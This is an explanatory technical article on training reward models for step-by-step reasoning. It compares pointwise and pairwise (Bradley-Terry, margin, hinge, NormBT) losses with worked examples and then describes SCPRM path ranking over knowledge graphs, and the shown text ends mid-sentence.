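# Pairwise ranking losses for reward models on reasoning paths: relative ranks against absolute scores

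## Reward models for reasoning and the two ways to train them

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a numerical score for how good it is. In research on reasoning, the text is a language model's solution to a question, with the steps written out before the answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts at one question can produce different solutions, some right and some wrong. The scores help to pick out a good solution when there is no answer key, and developers also use them to train the language model.

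Training a reward model means adjusting it to lower a loss, which is a penalty computed from its scores. A pointwise loss compares each score with its own target, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it trains the model to score the better item higher without setting a target value for either. Researchers disagree about which loss produces better reward models for reasoning.

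### Three solutions to one problem

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their work with a short algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a language model makes three attempts:

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 |
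| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 5x = 2(3x + 7) |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 5x = 6x + 14 |
| 4 | x = 14 | x = 7 | x = −14, so the numerator is 14 |

Solution A is right. Solution B goes wrong at step 3, where the 7 should have become 14. Solution C turns a minus into a plus at step 2, arrives at −14 and then drops the sign without justification, which happens to cancel the mistake.

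Each column is a *reasoning path*, the full sequence of steps from question to answer. A *prefix* is the question plus the steps taken so far. A and B share a prefix through step 2 and differ after that. A path is positive if it has no errors and negative if it has any, so C is negative even though its answer is correct.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores the path as a whole, and its training labels come from the final answer alone. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early one for GSM8K, their collection of grade-school word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. Under that rule, A and C get a 1 and B gets a 0. The 1 for C is a mistake, and an ORM trained on many such labels may produce false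 positives by accepting bad paths as good ones.

Models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people check the reasoning in GSM8K solutions whose final answers were correct. Of those solutions, 14.0% contained a faulty step in the best earlier system, compared with 3.4% in their own best system.

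A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. A good PRM would give B high scores for steps 1 and 2 and low scores from step 3 onwards, while its scores for C would fall at step 2. Whether this extra detail helps seems to depend on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues got nearly the same share of wrong answers when an ORM chose among solutions (14.8%) as when a PRM did (14.1%). On recent science and mathematics exams, Lightman and colleagues got 72.9% right with a PRM and 63.8% with an ORM. They trained those two models on different data, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model trained on the same solutions.

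The two kinds of model are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of one), so an ORM can also score a prefix. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched the step labels more closely than the final-answer labels they had trained it on, though they warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

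### Where the labels come from

Final-answer labels cost almost nothing where an answer key exists. Step labels are harder to get.

Some step labels come from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake get a 1, and everything from the mistake onwards gets a 0, so B becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and C becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left labels for 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, with a "neutral" option for steps that are misleading but technically valid. They trained their PRM only on the steps up to and including the first mistake.

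Some teams now use another language model for this job. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on question answering through search, reports 84% agreement between its labelling model and a human audit of 50 solutions. But an audit by a stronger model found agreement barely above chance on the pure reasoning steps (kappa 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Sampled continuations replace judgement with counting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They have a language model finish the solution several times from that step and check where each continuation ends up:

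$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^{\text{soft}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If one of eight continuations from solution B's faulty third step redoes the expansion and reaches 14, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1, the same as for a correct step. The opposite error can also occur, since all eight continuations of a correct step may fail on a hard problem. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, try to limit both errors by having the model attempt each problem 32 times and discarding the problems it always or never solves.

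They also reduce the computation needed for the counting. They first sample continuations from the midpoint of a wrong solution instead of after every step. If any continuation succeeds, the first error must lie in the second half; if none does, it very likely lies in the first half. They then split the chosen half and repeat the test. They also store old continuations in a tree and reuse them. Together, these methods produced 15 million labels with the computation that would otherwise have produced 200,000.

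The last main source is tree search itself. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of partial paths, with the question at the root and a candidate step at each node. Each round, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lays it out, has four phases: follow promising branches down to a leaf, add new steps there, carry the solution through to an answer, and update the value of every step along the way. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, add 1 to the running total q(s) of each step s on the path when the answer is right and subtract 1 when it is wrong. Dividing by the number of visits N(s) gives the step's *Q-value*, and the next round favours steps with a high value of

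$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}, \qquad Q(s) = \frac{q(s)}{N(s)}.$$

The square root is large for steps with few visits, so the search does not keep returning to the same branch. The constant c sets the weight of the square root term. If the search passes through A's third step 16 times and 12 of the visits end at 14, the Q-value is (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. Q-values need many visits to settle. Guan and colleagues attribute the weakness of their first reward model, which reached 75.2% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, to a budget of only eight rounds per problem. Their second reward model, with 16 rounds, reached 84.1% using the same solver, although a different language model had generated its training data.

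A Q-value of 0.5 here means a success rate of 0.75, because a score that averages +1 for each success and −1 for each failure equals twice the success rate minus 1. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) uses a third scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so 0.75 becomes about 1.1. All three scales rank steps in the same order, but a model trained to predict the scores themselves would learn different values from each.

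Labels differ in scale and, more fundamentally, in what they measure. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for *correctness* from labels for *value*, the chance of ending at the right answer. The two can differ for the same step. B's third step is wrong, yet its value is 0.125 because a later step can repair it, and a logically correct step may not make success more likely.

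### Scoring the example with pointwise losses

Write r for the model's score, between 0 and 1, and y for the label. The two common pointwise losses are cross-entropy and squared error:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right], \qquad L_{\text{SE}} = (r-y)^2.$$

With a label of 1 only the first term of the cross-entropy remains, and with a label of 0 only the second. Suppose an ORM gives the three solutions scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. With natural logarithms and final-answer labels, the losses are:

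| Solution | Score | Label | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Training on these labels pushes C's score up towards 1, and changing the loss would not correct C's wrong label. An annotator who reads the steps would label C 0 instead. Its cross-entropy would then be 1.20 and its squared error 0.49, and training would push the score down.

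Cross-entropy and squared error differ most on confident mistakes. A score of 0.99 for a solution labelled 0 gives a cross-entropy loss of 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the score approaches 1, while squared error never exceeds 1. This difference may matter little in practice, since Cobbe and colleagues used squared error and found that switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect. Both losses also work with soft labels. With a target of 0.125, each is smallest when the score is 0.125.

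Training a PRM applies the same formulas to each step and adds or averages the results. If a PRM scores B's steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 against labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the cross-entropies are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 0.22, an average of 0.27. To compare whole paths, the step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives B about 0.06, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest, 0.2.

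A pairwise loss would use none of these targets. For A and B under the ORM, it would depend only on the gap between their scores, which is 0.4.

### What developers do with the scores

In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n complete solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Beam search* builds solutions one step at a time, keeping only the few highest-scoring prefixes after each step. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) uses the scores to find promising branches, so a reward model that learned from one search can guide the next. *Reinforcement learning* trains the language model with the score as its reward, so that high-scoring solutions become more likely.

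### Pairing as a choice

Reward models for chat assistants usually learn from pairs because the data come in pairs. A person reads two replies and picks the better one, without scoring either. Reasoning data mostly come with a number for each item, such as a right-or-wrong label, a success rate or a Q-value, so developers who want to use a pairwise loss have to build the pairs themselves.

Converting step scores into preferences takes no new labels. Luo and colleagues turn the success rates p and q of two steps that follow the same prefix into a probability of ½(1 + p − q) that the first is better, so rates of 0.75 and 0.125 become a preference of 0.81. Guan and colleagues use Q-values only to pick the two best and two worst candidates at each step. They argue that even after extensive search, Q-values are too imprecise to serve as targets but reliable enough to tell good steps from bad ones.

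Both teams also trained pointwise models for comparison, and they reached opposite conclusions. Luo and colleagues measured how often each model classified a step correctly. The model trained on soft pointwise labels did so 70.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the pairwise model and 63.3% for the model trained on hard pointwise labels. Guan and colleagues measured how often a tree search guided by each model solved the problem. On MATH, the search solved 89.4% of problems with the pairwise model and 88.2% with the model trained using squared error on the Q-values. The pairwise model was ahead on all seven of their benchmarks, but by small margins, such as six of the 500 MATH problems and one of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.

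The disagreement may come partly from differences in what was measured. Classifying a single step as correct or incorrect requires a cut-off, so the score must be meaningful on its own, whereas a tree search mostly compares candidate steps with each other.

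## How a pairwise loss with a margin works

A pairwise loss turns the gap between two scores, such as the 0.4 between solutions A and B, into a penalty. Most pairwise reward models compute this penalty with a rule derived from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### From preferences to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a hidden strength p, which is a positive number. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

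$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three comparisons in four. A neural network's scores can be negative, so Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's term leaves only the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

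Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap equals the log-odds of A winning, so a gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.4 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.20 (ln 9, or odds of 9 to 1) gives 90%.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. The probability of a whole data set is a product with one factor per pair, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per pair. Writing r⁺ for the score of the better item and r⁻ for the score of the worse one, each term is

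$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}\right).$$

When the pairs come from correctness labels rather than a judge, the probability mostly reflects how reliable the labels are. If the labels never conflict, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

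One question can also produce many pairs. Four positive and four negative paths make 16 pairs, and each path appears in four of them. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant, on rankings of four to nine replies per prompt, which also produce overlapping pairs. Lambert recounts that the model overfitted when these pairs were shuffled into the data set separately, so OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt.

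### Why only the gap matters

Adding the same constant c to every score for one question changes nothing:

$$(r^+ + c) - (r^- + c) = r^+ - r^-.$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same loss as −0.5 and −0.9, or 100.8 and 100.4. Since both members of a pair answer the same question, adding a different constant to the scores for each question also leaves the loss unchanged. A pairwise loss therefore gives no direct reason for a good solution to one problem to score higher than a bad solution to another.

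The resulting scores can be hard to interpret on their own. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a pairwise model whose scores on a public benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A reply that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. But scores are sometimes comparable across questions. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, compares reward scores with human quality ratings on a seven-point scale and finds the scores well calibrated overall, despite the pairwise training. The loss does not guarantee this, and it presumably happens because one network scores the replies to every question and reuses what it has learned.

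### Adding a margin

A margin D is a constant subtracted from the gap before the logistic function:

$$L_D = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^- - D).$$

When the margin D is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When D is positive, a pair whose preferred path scores exactly D higher has the same loss as a tied pair would have with D = 0.

The effect on training is easier to see from the gradient, which determines how strongly each pair changes the model. Write g for the gap r⁺ − r⁻. The derivative of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is −σ(−z), and here z = g − D, so

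$$\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial r^+} = -\sigma(D - g), \qquad \frac{\partial L_D}{\partial r^-} = +\sigma(D - g).$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the better score and lowers the worse one with equal strength, σ(D − g), called the pair's *gradient weight*. This weight is close to 1 for a pair far short of the margin, 0.5 at the margin, and close to 0 far beyond it.

The *hinge loss* also uses a margin, but it has a hard cut-off:

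$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; D - g).$$

Its gradient weight is 1 while the gap is smaller than D and 0 once the gap is larger. Take a positive path with a score of −0.5 and a negative path with a score of −0.9, which again gives a gap of 0.4:

| Margin D | Logistic loss | Logistic weight | Hinge loss | Hinge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.513 | 0.401 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
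| 4 | 3.627 | 0.973 | 3.6 | 1 |

At D = 0.3 the pair already meets the margin, so the hinge loss has zero gradient, while the logistic loss still pushes the scores apart with nearly half its maximum gradient. At D = 4 the two losses are almost equal. The logistic loss is in effect a hinge loss with a rounded corner, and the two differ noticeably only near the margin.

Without a margin, a tied pair has a weight of 0.5, and a pair in the wrong order by 3 has a weight of 0.95. The largest gradients therefore come from pairs in the wrong order by a wide gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the weighting as a form of implicit hard-example mining, but its claim that pairs with similar scores have the largest gradients is slightly off.

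A large margin reduces the extra weight that the loss gives to misranked pairs. With D = 0, a pair in the wrong order by 3 has about 20 times the weight of a pair in the right order by 3 (0.953 against 0.047). With D = 4, the weights are 0.999 and 0.731, so the correctly ranked pair has about 73% of the weight of the misranked one.

### A margin depends on the scale of the scores

Whether a margin of 0.3 is large depends on how widely the scores spread. If a model's scores must lie between 0 and 1, the gap between two scores cannot exceed 1, so 0.3 is a substantial lead. No pair could reach a margin of 4, and every pair would keep a weight of at least 0.95 however well the model ranked it. If the scores have no limits and typical gaps are around 10, a margin of 0.3 has little effect. This makes margins difficult to compare across papers. SCPRM, a 2026 reward model for reasoning over networks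 of linked facts, uses a margin of 0.3, while Li and Li tried several margins for ranking steps.

When scores are unbounded, a model can satisfy a margin partly by stretching its scale. Multiplying every score by 10 makes every gap ten times larger without changing the order of any two paths, so wider gaps do not necessarily mean that the model is better at telling good paths from bad ones.

An experiment in mathematics tutoring fits this pattern. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model to score tutors' replies to students. They counted how many teaching criteria each reply met, such as giving guidance without giving away the answer, and used the difference between two counts as the margin. They then tested how often the model preferred an expert teacher's reply to a novice's. The margin nearly tripled the average gap between the two replies'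 scores, from 2.60 to 7.68, but accuracy barely changed, going from 0.80 to 0.79, or about five of the 482 test pairs. Adding 3,600 training pairs from another set of tutoring conversations raised accuracy to 0.84.

### Noisy labels and the size of the gap

Labels for reasoning contain mistakes, such as solution C's correct answer from faulty algebra. Suppose that labellers compare the same two paths many times, and 90% of the labels favour A. The training program cannot tell which labels are wrong, so it applies the margin to the flipped pairs as well, where B is supposed to win by D. With g now standing for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

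$$-0.9 \log \sigma(g - D) \;-\; 0.1 \log \sigma(-g - D).$$

The best-fitting gap is where the two pushes balance:

$$0.9\,\sigma(D - g) = 0.1\,\sigma(D + g).$$

Without a margin, the solution is e^g = 9, or a gap of 2.20, which correctly stands for a probability of 90%. With a margin, writing x for e^g turns the condition into a quadratic equation:

$$e^{-D}x^2 - 8x - 9e^{-D} = 0.$$

For D = 0.3, the positive root is about 11.6, which gives a gap of 2.45. Reading that gap as log-odds would give A a 92% chance of winning. For D = 4, the gap is 6.08 and the same reading would give 99.8%.

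The distortion grows as labels agree more. A margin of 0.3 adds nothing to the gap when labels split evenly, 0.07 when 60% agree, 0.25 when 90% agree, and nearly the full 0.3 when almost all agree. Pairs with more agreement still get wider gaps. In this idealised case, a margin doesn't harm a search that only needs to know which path is better, but it misleads a developer who wants a probability.

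The word "margin" sometimes refers to a multiplier on the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" of this kind, in which a pair with a large quality difference counts ten times as much as a pair with a slight one. Wang and colleagues call this a scaled loss. If the labels on both sides carry the same multiplier, it cancels out of the balance above, and the best gap stays at 2.20.

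### Evidence on margins

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) gives the usual argument for a margin, which is that a reward model should learn how much better one response is than another as well as which one is better. A constant margin doesn't provide this information because it is the same for every pair. Most experiments on general reward models therefore use human ratings to set a separate margin for each pair.

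For *Llama 2*, annotators chose the better of two replies and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The team tried small margins, from 1 down to 0, and large ones, from 3 down to 0. The large margins raised accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs, from 54.5% to 54.3%. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes. The team warns that this shift can matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the score as well as the order. Meta later removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

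Wang and colleagues compared the losses on one set of about 6,800 training pairs, with margins of 1, 2 or 3. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. They object that a margin can produce a large penalty for a correct ranking. With a margin of 3, a pair ranked correctly by a lead of 1 has a loss of 2.13, while under the plain loss a pair ranked wrongly by 1 has a loss of 1.31. The gradient for the first pair still points in the right direction, but the margin increases that pair's influence on training relative to pairs the model ranks wrongly.

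*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison with two smaller models, using differences in ratings as margins. The table shows accuracy in percent for each experiment with a margin inside the logistic function. The benchmarks differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Experiment | No margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, small margins | 62.5 | 63.0 |
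| *Llama 2*, large margins | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, starting from a chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, starting from a pointwise reward model | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Macina and colleagues | 80 | 79 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3B | 75.2 | 74.2 |

No margin here changed accuracy by much more than a point, and some changes were for the worse. Xie and colleagues suspect that their models overfitted to noisy ratings. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), however, reports better accuracy and downstream results from margins that adapt to the reward model's own confidence and so need no human ratings. Wang and colleagues got better results with the scaled loss (92.7 and 93.7 in the two settings) than with the margin (91.5 and 93.0). Knowing how strong a preference is can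 therefore help, but subtracting that strength from the gap may be a poor way to use it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested a wider range of losses on a 27-billion-parameter model with 80,000 preference pairs. They did not include the logistic loss with a margin, but they did include the hinge loss and a squared-error loss that pulls every gap towards exactly D:

| Loss | RewardBench average | Chat | Reasoning |
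|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, gap divided by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.3 |
| Focal (extra weight on hard pairs) | 93.6 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 96.3 |
| Squared error on the gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.5 |

The plain loss has the best average, largely because of its chat score. The four other pairwise losses in the table all score slightly higher on reasoning, but the differences are too small to mean much when they come from single training runs.

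The pointwise loss labels every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0. Most of its deficit is also in chat, where it is 21 points behind, compared with 1.6 points in reasoning. This is probably because a chat reply can be preferred over the other reply and still be mediocre, so a label of 1 means different things for different prompts, whereas a solution's correctness doesn't depend on the solution it is paired with. The result is therefore weak evidence against pointwise losses for reasoning.

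### Why near-identical solutions teach less

The gradient weight depends only on the scores and the margin. Xie and colleagues show that the full gradient also depends on how similar the network's representations of the two texts are.

The language model inside a reward model first converts a solution into a vector h, a long list of numbers that serves as its internal representation of the text. A final layer then computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w·h + b. The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap is w·(h⁺ − h⁻). The gradient for the weights w therefore has size

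$$\lVert \nabla_w L \rVert = \sigma(-g)\,\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert.$$

The first factor is the gradient weight without a margin, and the second is the distance between the two representations. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 0.4, but the distance is 20 in the first pair and 2 in the second. The gradients are then 8.0 and 0.8. The model ranks both pairs equally well, but the first pair changes the final layer ten times as much.

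This formula is exact for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound that grows with the distance, assuming that the representations change smoothly with the network's weights. In their measurements, the gradient of the full model did increase steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same gap.

This effect is strongest for reasoning pairs, which had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients of the four categories in RewardBench, because the two responses can be nearly identical. In one of the benchmark's programming pairs, both programs look for the largest prime factor of n by trying each candidate j. The correct program checks whether j is prime, while the faulty one checks whether n is prime, so they differ by a single letter. In a typical safety pair, by contrast, one reply refuses a harmful request and the other complies,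 so the texts have little in common.

The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance:

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\lVert h^+ - h^- \rVert + \epsilon}\,\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-).$$

Here μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the fraction as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower the loss by moving the representations apart. If μ is 10, the close pair in the example counts five times as much and the distant pair half as much, and both gradients become 4.0. The running average is needed because typical distances drift during training. Gemma 2B's average RewardBench score was 73.6 with the running average, 67.8 without it, and 72.3 with the plain loss.

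NormBT improved accuracy on Reasoning by 3 to 8 points across two base models and two data sets, and improved the overall average by 1 to 2 points. In a separate check with five random seeds per method, the gain on Reasoning was 5.2 ± 2.1 points, while the other categories barely changed. The replies that the NormBT reward models selected in best-of-n, with up to 402 samples, also scored higher under a larger reward model used as the judge.

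Adding a margin does not solve the same problem. A gradient weight cannot exceed 1, so a margin of any size could strengthen a pair with a weight of 0.401 by a factor of at most 2.5, and it would also strengthen distant pairs. When Xie and colleagues applied NormBT on top of the margin loss, the average for Gemma 2B rose from 71.2 to 72.3, which only returned it to the level of the plain loss.

Two reasoning paths that share every step up to the first mistake make a very informative pair, because almost nothing except the mistake can explain the difference in quality. Solutions A and B are such a pair, since they are identical until one writes 14 and the other writes 7. A pair with different methods, lengths and layouts gives the model many irrelevant differences to learn from, but the finding above implies that it would usually have the larger gradient under the plain loss.

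Dividing by the distance should help with pairs like A and B, although Xie and colleagues tested it on whole responses, using models with two and three billion parameters, and not on step-by-step scoring. When two solutions are close because they say the same thing in slightly different words, a preference between them is probably noise, and dividing by a small distance amplifies it. Xie and colleagues made such cases rarer by removing pairs with identical ratings from their data. This filter would work less well on labels from sampled continuations, because two equivalent steps can receive different success rates by chance.

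## Ranking whole paths in knowledge-graph reasoning

Knowledge graphs store facts as links between named things. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCPRM*, train a reward model to score good paths through such a graph above bad ones, using the logistic loss with a margin. They argue that "the relative ranks of path rewards are more crucial than those absolute rewards" because one question can have several valid paths with different meanings, so fitting each path's reward separately can make the model generalise worse.

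### Two routes to the same answer

A knowledge graph consists of triples that each join two entities by a relation, such as (breast cancer, associated gene, PTEN). In *knowledge-graph question answering*, a system starts at an entity named in the question and follows relations until it reaches an answer. The medical graph that Chen and colleagues built contains diseases, genes, microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) and research papers.

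Take the question "Which other diseases involve a microRNA that regulates a breast-cancer gene?" In a graph of this kind, two paths could both end at glioblastoma, a brain cancer:

| Step | Positive path | Negative path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breast cancer → PTEN (associated gene) | Breast cancer → PTEN (associated gene) |
| 2 | PTEN → miR-21 (regulating microRNA) | PTEN → a research paper (mentioned in) |
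| 3 | miR-21 → glioblastoma (associated disease) | The paper → glioblastoma (mentions) |

The negative path reaches the right answer by luck, like solution C in the algebra example, because a paper can mention a gene and a disease for many reasons. A valid path could also go through PDCD4, another gene that miR-21 regulates. Both valid paths should rank above the one through the paper, but the question gives no reason to rank the PTEN path above the PDCD4 path.

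The argument for ranking over pointwise losses is strongest when the targets are graded. If sampled continuations gave the two valid paths success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, a pointwise loss would train the model to reproduce a difference that doesn't matter. Right-or-wrong labels avoid this problem because both paths have a target of 1. A pointwise model must still push both scores towards 1, while a ranking model only has to score both paths above the invalid ones for the same question.

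### How SCPRM scores a path

SCPRM is a language model with two small output layers. One estimates the risk p that a step is wrong, given the question and the path so far. The other estimates w, a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the path matches what the question asks for. The reward after k steps is

$$r_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log(1-p_t) + \log w_k.$$

If the risk estimates are right, the sum is the log of the probability that every step so far is sound. The design borrows from A*, a search algorithm that ranks partial routes by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost.

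Chen and colleagues add logarithms to prevent what they call *risk compensation*, where good steps make up for a bad one. Suppose one path has three steps, each with a 0.80 chance of being sound, and another has four steps with chances of 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.95. The averages are 0.80 and 0.81, so the path with the probable mistake ranks higher. Multiplying the chances, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, gives 0.51 and 0.34, so the first path ranks higher.

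They attribute risk compensation to "vanilla" PRMs that average their step scores. But *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRM they cite under that name as taking the lowest step score, which cannot recover after a bad step. Lightman and colleagues had already multiplied step scores in 2023 instead of averaging them. Risk compensation therefore depends on how a model combines its step scores, and developers can avoid it with either kind of loss.

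The training target for w comes from comparing two sequences of types. A language model, with human review, reduces the question to a *schema*, here disease → gene → microRNA → disease. The path has a schema of its own, and the negative path's is disease → gene → paper → disease. A frozen embedding model converts both schemas into vectors, and the target is

$$R = \exp\left(-\lVert \text{question schema} - \text{path schema} \rVert^2\right),$$

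which is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. SCPRM learns w by squared error against R, so even the model built on the claim that ranks matter more does not learn from ranks alone.

### The two pairwise losses

Chen and colleagues count a path as positive only if it has no errors and reaches a correct answer. The main loss is a logistic loss with a margin of 0.3, applied to the rewards of the complete paths in each pair of a positive and a negative path.

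Suppose the model gives the two glioblastoma paths these estimates:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive path, risk p | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive path, closeness w | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **Positive path, reward r** | −0.74 | −0.51 | −0.37 |
| Negative path, risk p | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Negative path, closeness w | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Negative path, reward r** | −0.74 | −1.66 | −1.43 |

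The positive path's final reward is log 0.95 + log 0.90 + log 0.90 + log 0.90 = −0.37. The gap between the complete paths is 1.06, which gives a loss of 0.38.

This loss depends on the total risk of the negative path but not on where the risk falls. If the model had swapped the last two risks, giving the link to the paper 0.10 and the link to glioblastoma 0.60, it would have assigned the higher risk to the wrong step. The final reward would still be −1.43 and the loss 0.38.

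That mistake matters during a search, which has to judge a path before it is complete. With the swapped risks, the negative path's reward at step 2 is −0.85, not far below the positive path's −0.51. The search would probably go on extending it, and a research paper can link to many entities. To drop such a path early, the model needs a low reward at the step where the error happens. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second loss at l, the first faulty step of the negative path:

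$$L_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma(r^+_l - r^-_l - 0.3).$$

Here l is 2. Swapping the risks reduces the gap at step 2 from 1.15 to 0.34 and raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.68, so training now pushes the risk towards the step that should have it. The full training loss is the sum of the two pairwise losses plus the squared error on w, multiplied by a constant.

Because step 1 is the same in both paths, its risk cancels out of both pairwise losses. The model could set that risk to 0.05 or 0.95 without changing either loss, so a pair of paths that share a beginning gives no direct information about whether that beginning is sound.

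Some risk compensation also remains. The negative path's reward rises from −1.66 to −1.43 at the last step because w increases. Although the risk sum can never recover, the closeness term could add back up to 0.69 here.

A third limit is that the risk sum favours short paths, because every step lowers it. At a risk of 0.05 per step, a six-step path scores −0.31 and a two-step path −0.10. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier model for this bias against long paths. Their closeness term can offset the bias when the extra steps bring a path nearer to its goal, but doesn't remove it.

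Once trained, SCPRM guides a Monte Carlo tree search that starts from the entity in the question. The system takes the k highest-reward paths and returns their final entities as answers. Because k is fixed in advance, the search only needs to compare paths for the same question.

Choosing how many answers to return is harder, because one cut-off must work across questions. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns path scores from positive and negative paths, with lower scores for better paths, and then sets the cut-off on separate questions with known answers. In the standard version of this method, with 99 such questions and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score of a correct answer. For new questions from the same source, the set of answers at or below the cut-off contains a correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds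 for any scoring model, but if scores run higher on some questions than on others, the cut-off has to be loose and the sets become large.

### Results against other reward models

Chen and colleagues tested SCPRM on three sets of questions: 669 on diseases and microRNAs, 2,164 on Chinese criminal law, and 3,531 from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a general-knowledge benchmark. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the medical and legal questions from templates. They trained each reward model on three base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, and compared SCPRM with three others:

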